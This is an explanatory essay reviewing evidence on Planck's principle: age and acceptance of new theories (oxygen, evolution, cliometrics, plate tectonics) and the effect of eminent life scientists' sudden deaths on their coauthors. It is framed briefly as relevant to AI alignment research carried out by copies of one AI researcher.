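# Do fields change when a dominant scientist dies? The evidence, and what it implies for copied AI researchers

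## What Planck claimed and how it can be tested

Planck's principle is the claim that science changes because the opponents of a new idea die and newcomers replace them, not because anyone persuades the opponents. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), whose work on heat radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Historians, sociologists and economists have tested the claim by comparing when scientists of different ages adopted a new theory, and by tracking what happened to research areas after a leading scientist died. Their results seem to conflict, largely because people have used Planck's name for several different claims.

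AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One proposal is to give this research to many copies of an AI system that imitates one trusted researcher. The copies would never have to retire or die, so if fields correct their mistakes mainly when people leave, mistakes in alignment research could last a long time.

### The dispute behind the remark

In *A Scientific Autobiography*, Planck wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents and making ...", but because they die and the next generation grows up already knowing it. The book came out in German in 1948, the year after his death.

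Planck wrote in German that a new truth "tends" (*pflegt*) not to win by persuasion, but Frank Gaynor's 1949 English translation, *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*, drops the hedge. In another passage, quoted in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020), Planck says that an important innovation "rarely makes its way by gradually winning over and converting its opponents". A few converts therefore don't refute him, but mass conversion would.

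The remark closes a story about thermodynamics. Planck's 1879 doctoral dissertation was on the second law, which he stated as the principle that nothing can completely reverse the conduction of heat. He disagreed with most physicists of the time, who compared heat passing from a hot body to a cold one to a weight sinking from a height. Without friction, a sinking weight can lift an equal weight on the other end of a rope, so the process can be undone, but nobody can return heat to the hotter body without leaving some change elsewhere. By his own account, the dissertation had no effect. Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it, Gustav Kirchhoff disapproved of it, and Rudolf Clausius, whose work it built on, didn't answer Planck's letters.

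The quarrel later continued with the energeticists, whose best-known members included the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. They still compared heat flow to a falling weight and held that the second law did not need irreversibility. They also disputed the existence of an absolute zero, arguing that one can measure only differences in temperature, as with height. Planck recalled that he could not get a hearing against the authority of Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. His side won through the work of Ludwig Boltzmann, who, according to Physics World, had proposed in 1872 that entropy (the quantity that rises in every irreversible process) results from the collective motion of molecules. As the atomic theory gained acceptance, so did Planck's distinction between heat flow and a falling weight, and he called his own contribution "entirely superfluous".

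Albert Einstein remembered this differently. In *Max Planck as Scientist*, he credited Planck's 1896 polemic against energetics with "a significant influence" on people in the field, so some of them may have been more receptive than Planck thought.

The more damaging objection comes from the sociologist Peter Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, a study of how geologists took up plate tectonics. Messeri pointed out that the energetics dispute is a poor example of the principle Planck drew from it. On Planck's own sketchy chronology, little more than ten years passed between his first failures to gain recognition and the general acceptance of his view. The camps weren't divided by age either. Ostwald, on the losing side, was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, on the winning side, was fourteen years older. Ten years seems too short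 if we count from 1879, since Planck was still writing against energetics in 1896. But even on a longer count the example is a poor one, because the new view was accepted before Ostwald died in 1932.

Planck's own change of mind, which he describes a few pages from the famous sentence, is another counterexample. He admits that during the dispute he was indifferent and even somewhat hostile to Boltzmann's atomic theory. He believed that the increase of entropy was a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann treated it as a matter of probability. In 1900, aged 42, Planck needed a physical basis for his new formula for heat radiation, and he found it by adopting Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability.

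Planck's autobiography ties the remark to energetics, though people often assume he was complaining about the reception of quantum theory, as Samuel Barondes suggests in *Science Advances By Funerals*. Quantum theory would have been no better an example. The morning after Planck presented his radiation formula, his colleague Heinrich Rubens came to tell him that it matched Rubens's measurements. Two other experimenters, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, at first thought they had found discrepancies, then traced them to an error in calculation and withdrew their objections. Final acceptance of the full theory took longer, eleven years according to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Clerestory quotes. Barondes concludes that people change their minds quickly when decisive experiments are easy, without anyone having to die, but that a weak position can outlast its defenders by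 generations when such experiments are hard to come by. On that view, the ease of testing matters more than who is alive, and a field could keep a mistake even after all its leaders had died.

### Kuhn, normal science and the "funeral" wording

The remark owes much of its fame to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who quoted it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He placed it next to a passage in which Charles Darwin said he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and was counting on young ones. Kuhn argued that scientists who resist a new framework are confident that the old one will solve its remaining problems, and that they need this confidence to do detailed research at all. He thought no proof could force them to switch, because the two sides disagree about which problems matter and what would count as a solution. He therefore rejected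 the usual reading of such passages as evidence that scientists are too human to admit error.

Kuhn thought that deaths explain only part of how a field changes. In his view, most scientists "can be reached in one way or another", they convert a few at a time, and the profession reunites once the last holdouts have died. A community can therefore adopt a new view without every member accepting it.

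Kuhn's distinction between normal science and revolution matters for reading the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes normal science as puzzle-solving: researchers share theories, instruments and standards, and work on problems they expect those tools to solve. They set aside or explain away results that don't fit. If especially troublesome results accumulate, researchers can lose confidence in this shared framework, and a revolution may follow in which they replace parts of it. Planck's remark sounds as if it is about revolutions, but much of the best recent evidence concerns normal science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a study of the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, gives a reason for studying normal science. Revolutions are rare, and a scientist who ignores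 one already under way suffers badly for it. In ordinary research, no overwhelming new truth settles disagreements, which leaves more room for reputation and influence.

The "funeral" in that title isn't Planck's word. Garson O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traced the phrase "funeral by funeral" to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck with the idea. Samuelson also used it in the 1976 edition of his textbook *Economics*, in a passage on the Keynesian revolution that invokes Kuhn. The slogan is harsher than Planck's sentence because it keeps the deaths of opponents but leaves out the arrival of a generation familiar with the new idea.

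### Four claims in one remark

At least four claims travel under Planck's name:

- Older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones do.
- Holdouts die without changing their minds.
- A living leader deters other people from pursuing rival ideas.
- When a leader departs, the field's beliefs become truer.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, older scientists might accept a new theory two years after their students do, in which case the field would change after a short delay without anyone having to die.

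Testing the claim about age requires knowing when each scientist accepted the new theory, usually dated by their first publication that relies on it, and how old they were when the theory appeared. The comparison has to account for specialty and standing, since an older scientist may be slow because the theory bears less on their work. The sample is also biased because historians mostly study theories that won, so every delay looks like obstinacy, even though the same delay in accepting a theory that later collapsed would look wise.

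Evidence on who tries new ideas also bears on this claim, though less directly. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 to identify papers that built on new ideas, and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to do so. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author (in biomedicine, usually the head of the laboratory) were more likely to try newer ideas than papers by any other kind of team. This doesn't fit well with the view that older scientists hold back younger ones. The study also measures something milder than the resistance Planck had in mind, because a biologist who doesn't use a new technique doesn't necessarily oppose it.

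Researchers could test whether holdouts die unconverted by following a theory's known opponents to the end of their careers and counting how many accepted it. Almost every theory has a few opponents who never do, so it is more useful to measure how much of the field's shift came from people changing their minds and how much came from turnover, as newcomers replaced researchers who left. The speed of the shift gives a rough estimate. If careers last about 35 years and a field has similar numbers at every age, turnover replaces fewer than a third of its members in ten years. If the field goes from general rejection to near-unanimous acceptance in that time, most of the shift must have come from people changing their minds.

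Deterrence differs from both stubbornness and what Planck complained of. He said that he could not get a hearing against the authority of Ostwald and his allies, but he kept arguing his case. A deterred scientist either never takes up the rival idea or drops it. A leader might deter challengers by controlling who gets funded, published or hired (gatekeeping), or because few people want to argue with someone so eminent. The leader need not be closed-minded. Comparing fields that have a dominant scientist with fields that don't can't show a leader's effect, because such fields differ in too many other ways. A star may have made a field flourish, or may have been drawn to one that was already flourishing. A fair test needs a leader to leave for reasons unrelated to the state of the field.

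The claim about truth is the hardest to test, and it matters most to anyone worried about an entrenched mistake, meaning a false belief that a field keeps building on because its leading people hold it. Planck could take the claim for granted because his side had won and he knew which side had been right. Counts of papers and citations can't test it directly, because they measure activity and attention, which would also rise if a leader's death let in a fashionable error. Kuhn noticed a related problem. The camp that wins a revolution will naturally describe the result as progress, and it trains the next generation, whose citations a later researcher would count. Kuhn also doubted that changes of framework bring scientists closer to the truth at all, but the point about citations doesn't depend on that.

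A direct test would need a measure that doesn't depend on what is fashionable in the field. Researchers could list specific propositions that a field accepted when its leader left, then wait for replications, better measurements or clinical trials to settle them. They could then check whether the field had dropped its false beliefs sooner than fields whose leaders stayed. Azoulay and colleagues do not claim to have done this. They call the new work that follows a star's death substantial "at least as measured by long-run citation impact", describe the implications for social welfare as ambiguous, and decline to draw policy conclusions.

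### Deaths as natural experiments

The ideal test of deterrence would be to remove leading scientists from randomly chosen fields and see what happened. A natural experiment is an event that nobody arranged for research but that separates cases roughly at random. The death of an active scientist comes fairly close to this. Retirement is worse, since people may retire because their field is already declining, in which case the decline caused the departure. Sudden deaths make a better test than deaths after long illness, which give colleagues time to adjust and may slow the scientist's work for years beforehand.

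Fields grow, peak and shrink on their own, so comparing a field before and after a star's death can't isolate the effect of the death, even when its timing suits the comparison. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in the affected field with the change over the same years in a similar control field whose star did not die.

Take an invented case. A field publishes 50 papers a year before its star dies and 45 a year afterwards, which looks like a loss. A control field also starts at 50 papers a year but falls to 40. The estimated effect of the death is the first change minus the second:

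(45 − 50) − (40 − 50) = −5 + 10 = +5 papers a year.

The star's field shrank, yet it published 12.5 per cent more than the 40 papers one would have expected had the star lived.

The estimate depends on the expected 40, which is correct only if the two fields would have moved in parallel without the death. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the fields moved in parallel before the death. If the star's field was already declining more slowly, the extra five papers may have nothing to do with the death.

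The control field also has to be unaffected by the death. Suppose two of the five extra papers came from people who left the control field to work in the star's. Without the death, the control field would have published 42 papers, so the true effect on the star's field is three papers rather than five. Azoulay and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping control fields built around an article too close in subject to the star's own, but scientists can still move between distant subjects.

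A star scientist's death may remove an obstacle to change, but it also deprives students and coauthors of a source of ideas and support. The star's laboratory may close and the grants may end. Collaborators' output can fall while other people's rises, so the field's total may hide both changes. Researchers therefore count papers by the star's collaborators separately from papers by everyone else.

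Planck was talking about scientists who opposed a truth, but these studies select stars by their funding, citations, patents or honours, not by whether they were wrong. Most such people presumably earned their position by being right about something important. When a star who was right dies, the field also loses a leader, and the newcomers who then arrive may bring worse ideas.

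## Oxygen, evolution and plate tectonics: did older scientists convert later?

Antoine Lavoisier, whose theory of burning transformed chemistry in the late eighteenth century, didn't expect his colleagues to accept it quickly. In a passage quoted by the blog Nintil, he wrote that people who had held one view of nature for most of their careers would struggle to give it up, and that he was glad to see the young coming to chemistry without prejudice. Darwin put his hopes in young naturalists for much the same reason. Since the 1970s, several researchers have checked such expectations against records of who accepted a theory and when. Younger scientists often did convert sooner, but in most of these studies age explains little of the difference between scientists. In the case of plate tectonics, the earliest converts had been working about twenty years longer than colleagues who hadn't converted.

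### Lavoisier's first converts

Most chemists before Lavoisier believed that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier argued that the body combines with oxygen from the air. The sociologist H. Gilman McCann studied papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that older authors were less likely to use the oxygen theory, as Lavoisier and Planck would both have predicted.

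According to the summary of McCann's work in Messeri's study of plate tectonics, the converts of 1772 to 1777 were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, who was only in his early thirties. Youth made a difference only after 1785, in the decade when most conversions happened. A single correlation for the whole period mostly reflects that decade and hides the earlier pattern.

McCann also argued that the age of the community mattered, as well as the age of each member. French scientists were getting younger on average in these years and British scientists older, and he thought the ageing of the British community slowed acceptance among its members of every age. If he was right, young British chemists held back partly because of the older people around them, which is closer to deterrence than to stubbornness. But comparing two countries can't establish much. The French had other reasons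 to convert first, since Lavoisier worked in Paris and Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston all his life, was British.

### Darwin's British readers

The best-known test is *Planck's Principle* (1978), by the philosopher David Hull and his coauthors Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond. They asked how soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 British scientists accepted that species evolve. According to Nintil, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted evolution within ten years. They were 8.5 years younger on average than the rest (39.6 versus 48.1), but age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance. Among those who converted by 1869, age in 1859 had no relation to how soon they converted.

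Age could explain so little despite a gap of eight and a half years if ages varied widely across the sample, with a standard deviation of roughly twelve years or more. In that case there were plenty of young holdouts and elderly converts, and guesses about a scientist's opinion based on his age would often have been wrong.

Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker returned to the question in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). According to Howard Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance. That would be stronger evidence against an age effect than the original study, which found a weak one. The sample also has eleven more people, possibly because a count of who had converted by 1869 leaves out anyone who died before then, while a study that follows opinions year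 by year can include them. If so, the difference matters a good deal here, because Planck was talking about people like a scientist who died in 1864 still rejecting evolution.

Whether a study counts an older scientist as an opponent or a convert can depend on its cut-off date. The geologist Charles Lyell, born in 1797, accepted evolution only in the tenth edition of his *Principles of Geology*, when he was about seventy. He had admitted to Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley that his feelings held him back more than his judgment did. The New York Academy of Sciences' *From the Annals Archive How Darwin Upended the World* dates the tenth edition to 1869, so a study that stopped in 1865 would have missed his conversion.

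The philosopher K. Brad Wray points out in *Reflections on Method in Philosophy of Science* that Hull and his coauthors looked at whether scientists believed that species evolve, not whether they believed in natural selection, Darwin's account of how species evolve. According to the New York Academy of Sciences, Darwin himself spent ten years assuring his acquaintances that he wouldn't press them on natural selection if they would only admit that species change.

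Practically every biologist had accepted evolution by 1880, but natural selection lost ground to rival explanations over the rest of the century and recovered only well into the next one. Darwin's original opponents were dying off in those decades, and the generation that grew up with his ideas moved away from natural selection, which later proved right. A study of natural selection over the same period would therefore have found much slower acceptance, and a new generation making its field's beliefs less accurate for a while.

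### Counting economic historians

Diamond asked the same question about his own discipline. Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study economic history, and by the 1970s it had split economic historians into those who practised it and those who didn't. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), Diamond classified 117 people as cliometricians or not, apparently using a 1977 directory of the Economic History Association's members. He then used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to test how well birth year predicted who was a cliometrician. Birth year was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link, but again it explained less than 10 per cent of the variance.

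This is a weaker test of Planck's principle than the Darwin study, because it records who was a cliometrician at one moment, not when anyone changed their mind. Cliometrics is also as much a skill as a belief. Diamond noted that economic theories of training seem to predict slower adoption by older people. Someone with ten working years left has less time to benefit from learning statistics than someone with thirty, so an older historian could think cliometrics sound and still sensibly leave it to others.

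Good data for such tests are hard to find. Diamond also wanted to study the acceptance of marginal utility theory, which explains prices by the value people place on one more unit of a good, but he had few names and couldn't determine when each economist accepted the theory. The people who later accepted it were also only between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared in 1871, so the sample included nobody old enough to be set in their ways.

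### The oldest moved first on plate tectonics

Messeri's study is the most informative of the group because it follows one field from before its change in opinion until after it. Plate tectonics is the theory that the earth's crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the layer beneath. Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that the continents drift, but by the end of the 1920s most geologists had rejected the idea, often with hostility. British geophysicists revived interest in the mid-1950s when they reconstructed the earth's ancient magnetic field. A few distinguished scientists, including Harry Hess of Princeton, then argued for a moving crust, but most of their colleagues still thought the idea absurd well into the 1960s. Discoveries in marine geology, magnetism and seismology in 1966 and 1967 persuaded many of them, and by the early 1970s the great majority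 of earth scientists had accepted the theory.

Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists doing relevant research in those years. He looked for the year each one switched from research that assumes the crust stays put to "mobilist" research, which assumes it moves sideways. He also collected information on their training, research interests and careers to separate the effect of age, measured by length of career, from those of specialty and eminence.

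Before 1966, the few scientists who adopted the mobilist programme were much older than the rest. Those who had adopted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the gap was 23 years. Once opinion began to shift in 1966, the gap narrowed, and by the end the converts were younger than the holdouts.

Nineteen years is more than half of a 35-year career, so this is a very large difference, in the opposite direction from what Planck's principle predicts. The early averages come from only a few people, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, and most senior earth scientists were not early converts. Still, McCann had found the same pattern among chemists adopting the oxygen theory two centuries before plate tectonics, where converts were older at first and younger later.

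Messeri argued that supporting a new theory in print can damage a scientist's career when most of the field regards the idea as heresy. He called this a high-risk context. Scientists without permanent jobs have the most to lose, while those with tenure and a reputation can take the risk more safely. Once the idea has a sizeable following, the risk is low, and adoption depends on how much each person wants to switch. Younger scientists then move faster because they are less committed to the old view and have more years to benefit from the new one. On this account, the young may be keener all along but can act on it only when it has become safe.

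If the risk account is right, the age gap should reverse as a theory gains ground, and it did in the plate tectonics data. Diamond's result also fits, since cliometrics was well established by 1977 and its practitioners tended to be younger. The Darwin study fits less well. Evolution was highly controversial in the early 1860s, so the earliest converts should have been older than later ones, but Hull and his coauthors found no such relation. This may be because many Victorian naturalists had private incomes and no career to endanger, but that is a guess.

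The early conversions of senior scientists may have other explanations. Senior scientists may have had better access to unpublished data from research ships, or may have been more likely to write broad surveys, which require an author to take a side. Nintil also doubts that tenure frees people as much as the argument requires, because tenured professors still have to place their students and junior staff in jobs, and so have to pursue work that will impress whoever hires them. This objection weakens the account but doesn't overturn it, since the professor still runs less risk than the students do.

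A more basic limit is that Messeri could date only what people published. If younger earth scientists kept quiet until 1966 because speaking up was dangerous, some of them may have been convinced years before their first mobilist paper. His results therefore show that older scientists were the first to commit themselves publicly, but not that they were the first to believe. If his explanation is right, plate tectonics is an example of people avoiding a correct idea because they feared the general opinion of their field, though not necessarily that of any one leader.

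### Five years or forty

The physicist James Trefil writes that earth scientists, faced with overwhelming data, gave up the fixed earth in less than five years. That is much too short a time for one generation to replace another. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, likewise read Messeri's study as showing that the theory needed no generational turnover to win. They also offer a way to put numbers on the point, which they adapted from evolutionary biology. For a field whose size stays constant, the change in the share of its members who accept a theory is

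i(I − A) + e(A − E) + r × c.

Here A is the share of scientists who accept the theory at the start. Newcomers make up a fraction i of the field, and a share I of them accept the theory. A fraction e leaves, and a share E of the leavers accepted it. The remaining fraction, r, stays, and acceptance within this group rises by c. The three terms measure the effects of arrivals, departures and changes of mind.

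Suppose that acceptance of a theory rises from 10 to 90 per cent in five years. With careers of 35 years, about 14 per cent of the field leaves in that time and as many people join. Even if all the leavers reject the theory and all the newcomers accept it, turnover raises acceptance by only 14 percentage points. The other 66 points have to come from people who changed their minds. Newcomers would have more effect in a growing field, but the field would have to grow enormously for turnover to explain most of the change.

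Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to novels, tracing the topics of 23,162 works by 6,177 authors published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover did matter more than individual change, which favours Planck, but even here the arrival of new authors had almost twice the effect of the departure of old ones. Sobchuk and Beheim attribute that difference to the unequal lengths of authors' careers. It isn't surprising that novelists changed less than geologists, since fiction has no experiments that could force an author to change course.

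The calculation for plate tectonics depends on counting from the mid-1960s. If we count from the 1920s, when geologists first debated continental drift widely, acceptance took some forty years, and most of Wegener's original critics had retired or died by the end. Counted that way, the case fits Planck's claim much better. But the critics may have had good reason to wait. Trefil points out that the theory geologists eventually accepted was different from Wegener's, which had no workable mechanism for moving continents and made false claims, for instance that the continents' average height would increase over time. The decisive measurements also didn't exist before the 1960s. The delay seems to have been due more to missing evidence than to living opponents, although hostility to the idea may well have slowed the search for that evidence.

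The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the change, remembers the evidence as less complete than Trefil suggests. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), he writes that researchers adopted the model in large numbers before anyone had demonstrated it, while a few major observations still seemed to contradict it. They put these observations "on the back burner" and judged the theory on how much it explained overall. They turned out to be right, but their example shows that a whole field can change its mind quickly on the balance of evidence, without waiting for proof, and this doesn't guarantee that the new belief is true.

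### The theories that lost

All the ideas discussed so far won. If powerful old scientists did kill a good idea, it would have no converts to count, and no historian would think to include it. A researcher working in 1950, for example, would have left continental drift out of a study like these. So these studies can measure how quickly older scientists accept ideas that prevail, but not how many good ideas they stopped. The choice of cases probably also makes scientists look easier to persuade than they are, since an idea that wins within a few years tends to have unusually strong evidence.

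A few studies do include ideas that failed. In the late 1960s some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, polywater, which turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Nintil reports that a 1988 study by Diamond found young scientists no more likely than old ones to believe in polywater.

The largest collection of cases is "Openness to scientific innovation", a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius* that covers 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists. By Nintil's account, scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as older ones, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents. These results favour Planck's view much more than the single-case studies do. Some of the difference may come from selection, since historians tend to record the people who fought hardest, and the age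 gap was almost twice as large among the most committed on each side.

The average also covers very different cases. The correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50 for Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis, so age explained about a quarter of the variation in who accepted it. For the nineteenth-century case against spontaneous generation, the idea that life can arise from dead matter, the correlation was +0.09 in a sample of 43, too small to distinguish from zero. The biologists who made that case were defending the more conservative position, and they were largely right. If younger scientists are more open to new ideas in general, they will also be more open to bad ones, and Freud's theory, where youth mattered most, has since lost much of its scientific standing.

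Small samples are a problem for the single-case studies, particularly those that found no effect. Hull and his coauthors had only 50 converts in whom to test whether age was linked to speed of conversion. In a group that small, age could explain up to about 8 per cent of the variation in timing and still fail the usual test of significance. It is safer to say that they ruled out a strong effect of age than that age had no effect.

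The far larger biomedical study *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* did find that age affects the use of new ideas. Nintil puts the figures at 22 per cent for researchers just starting out and 15 per cent for those forty years into their careers. Scientists also cite older work as they age, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Nintil concludes that older scientists aren't especially late to accept that a central belief of their field was wrong, but may be slow to notice a new method that would help them. That seems to fit both kinds of evidence.

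### How much of Planck's principle is a myth?

Wray concludes that "Planck's Principle is thus a myth." He bases this on Hull and his coauthors' finding that age had little effect on when British scientists accepted evolution. He also tested Kuhn's related idea that young scientists and outsiders are the most likely to develop revolutionary theories. Wray worked out how old each discoverer had been in the revolutions Kuhn discusses, and found that middle-aged scientists made such discoveries more often than any other group. Fischer gives their average age as 38.

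The "myth" verdict applies to the claim that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones, and even there it is too strong. The holdouts of 1869 were older, birth year predicted who became a cliometrician, and age had a sizeable effect across the 28 controversies. It would be fairer to say that the effect is usually weak, varies a lot from case to case, and can reverse while a theory is still disreputable.

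Wray also describes the principle as the claim that a new theory can take hold only once the older generation has died. The evidence against this version is stronger. Three quarters of the British sample accepted evolution within ten years, and earth scientists changed their minds even faster.

Some holdouts did die unconverted, as Planck said. Priestley never accepted oxygen, and the naturalist Louis Agassiz never accepted evolution. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected continental drift until he died in 1989, but most of his colleagues had accepted that continents move some twenty years earlier.

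Hull, Diamond and Messeri recorded what individuals came to accept, so Wray's evidence doesn't show whether a living leader keeps rivals away, or whether a field's beliefs improve when the leader goes. We can infer little about a scientist's control over a field from his opinions, since an eminent geologist could have accepted plate tectonics in 1967 and still decided who got grants and which questions were worth asking. The closest evidence of deterrence in these studies comes from Messeri's younger scientists, who waited until it was safe, but he couldn't observe what they would have done if a particular senior colleague had disappeared.

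## What 112 sudden deaths did to the stars' coauthors

The deaths of active scientists make possible the comparison that Messeri couldn't make. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. Coauthors are the people a star is most likely to have helped, so the result shows some of what a field loses when its leader dies, but not whether the leader was keeping anyone else out.

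### Finding the stars and their coauthors

The team began with 10,349 "elite" life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. Scientists qualified if they ranked near the top in funding, citations or patents, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences, or had won one of several competitive awards, some for early-career researchers. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. The team used obituaries, which usually give a cause of death, to exclude 136 people whose colleagues could have expected the death. The remaining 112 died at 57 on average, after publishing about 140 papers each.

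To find the coauthors, the team collected each star's papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and matched the names on them to a register of 230,000 faculty members at US medical schools. This produced 5,267 coauthors, an average of 47 per star. Students and postdoctoral researchers are missing unless they later joined a medical faculty, so the results mostly describe established scientists, many with their own laboratories. The median coauthor had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old when the star died.

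The team drew its controls from people who had written with elite scientists who did not die. They sorted both sets of coauthors into narrow groups by year of degree, past and current output, how often and how recently they had worked with their star, and how highly cited that star was. They then matched each bereaved coauthor with a control picked at random from the same group, and found a match for 96 per cent. Output in the two sets had followed similar paths up to the death, as a difference-in-differences comparison requires. The result also held when the team removed controls who had close links to the bereaved coauthors, since the death might have affected those controls too.

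### A loss that grows and lasts

A count of papers gives a minor report the same weight as a breakthrough, so Azoulay and his coauthors weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the average article in that journal. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 10 counts as much as five papers in a journal with an impact factor of 2. This weighting is crude because all papers in a journal count equally, regardless of quality.

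Their model treats a coauthor's expected output in a given year as

exp(β × D + other terms),

where D is 0 until the star dies and 1 from the following year on. The other terms allow for the calendar year, the coauthor's career stage and permanent differences between people. The percentage change after the death is then exp(β) − 1. For all papers β was −0.086, a fall of 8.2 per cent. Some of this is unavoidable, since a dead star writes no more joint papers. When the team counted only papers written without the star, β was −0.054, a fall of 5.3 per cent. The margin of error on the second figure runs from less than 1 per cent to almost 10, so a loss is likely but its size is quite uncertain.

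The loss built up gradually, became statistically detectable after three or four years, and showed no sign of fading fifteen years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues argue that this doesn't look like grief. They suggest that coauthors can work on the star's last ideas for a while, and that the loss appears when they need a new grant. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, typically last three to five years. Younger coauthors lost more, while those over 25 years past their final degree had no detectable loss. The team also assigned invented death dates to the control coauthors' stars and found no effect, so the model doesn't seem to generate losses by itself.

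### Skills, access or ideas

Whether a fall in the coauthors' output is a loss to science depends on its cause. If the star mainly steered grants and journal space towards friends, the death would free those resources for other people, who might use them just as well. If the star was a source of ideas, however, the coauthors lose something that nobody else gains. Joint projects may also have stalled without the star's skills, in which case the damage should be worst for people who were still working with the star.

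The team tried to tell these explanations apart by asking which coauthors lost the most. Lost skills should hurt frequent and recent collaborators. Lost access should hurt former students, and coauthors of stars who sat on the NIH panels that review grant applications. Lost ideas should hurt people working on the same problems as the star. To find them, the team calculated what share of the standard subject keywords PubMed attached to each coauthor's papers also appeared on the star's. They left out joint papers, which would have made any pair look similar.

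The table shows the difference between each group's change in output and that of its comparison coauthors. The figures come from the coefficients and standard errors that Azoulay and colleagues report, and the last column gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Group of coauthors | Extra change in output | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter by subject | −11% | −21% to 0% |
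| Same institution as the star | +4% | −4% to +13% |
| Ten or more joint papers (compared with one or two) | −3% | −15% to +11% |
| Joint paper in the star's last three years | −2% | −9% to +5% |
| Former trainees of the star | +6% | −8% to +21% |
| Star had recently sat on an NIH panel | +4% | −8% to +18% |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | −8% | −16% to +1% |
| Star in the top quarter for NIH funding | −3% | −12% to +7% |

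Similarity of research topic made the largest difference. Output fell by about 17 per cent among the quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's, and by 6.5 per cent among the rest. (The paper's text gives the extra loss as 12.2 per cent, but its coefficient of −0.115 implies 10.9.) Coauthors of heavily cited stars also seem to have lost more output, while those of heavily funded stars did not, which again suggests that ideas mattered more than money. Working in the same place as the star made no clear difference, which Azoulay told MIT News was "the big surprise".

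The case for ideas is still weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the range for closeness of subject just reaches zero. The tests of access are even weaker. Only about five of the 112 stars had sat on an NIH panel in their last five years, and the range for their coauthors includes an extra loss of 8 per cent, as large as the whole average effect. So the team found no evidence that access mattered, but couldn't rule it out. Closeness of subject could also reflect access, because a star who edits a field's main journal can do the most for people in that field. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out influence over journals.

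*Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl 2012), a study of 149 immunologists who died, provides better evidence against the access explanation. Oettl measured how helpful each had been by how often other scientists thanked them in print. After the death of someone both highly productive and helpful, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 16 per cent relative to the change after an ordinary scientist's death. It showed no such fall when the dead scientist had been productive but not especially helpful. The losses were largest after the deaths of scientists whom others had thanked for criticism and advice. If stars mattered only for their standing, coauthors' output should also have fallen after the deaths of the less helpful ones. But scientists also thank powerful people out of politeness, so thanks are an imperfect measure of helpfulness.

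### Close and distant collaborators

Azoulay and his coauthors had too little data to trace how the loss changed with each step away from the star's subject. Si and Wang (2026) looked at this more closely in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*. They searched for life scientists whose output had dropped from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three within two years, then used obituaries and similar records to separate sudden deaths from retirements and other departures. This left 63 scientists who died between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 star–coauthor pairs.

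They measure the intellectual distance between two scientists using the journals they publish in. Two journals are close if they cite the same journals in similar proportions, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two scientists is the average over all pairs of papers, one from each scientist, again leaving out joint work. Suppose the star published two papers in journal A, the coauthor published one in A and one in B, and the distance between A and B is 0.6. Two of the four pairs have distance 0 and two have 0.6, so the scientists are 0.3 apart. The average distance in the sample was 0.62.

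Si and Wang compared the closest 40 per cent of coauthors and the most distant 15 per cent with the group in between. After the death, the close coauthors' output weighted by impact factor fell by 18.3 per cent relative to the middle group. Their number of highly cited papers, roughly the top 15 per cent for their field and year, fell by 10.6 per cent. Neither measure fell significantly for the distant coauthors. Both groups published fewer papers than the middle group, 11.1 per cent fewer for the close coauthors and 13.5 per cent fewer for the distant ones. The middle group's number of papers hardly changed.

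Si and Wang's explanation is that excellent work depends on a detailed understanding that people share only when their expertise overlaps, while a coauthor with very different expertise contributes a skill that is hard to replace. A biologist who loses a statistician, for example, may finish fewer papers without losing the source of their best ideas. On this account, losing a coauthor's skills matters more than Azoulay and colleagues found, but mainly for how much people publish.

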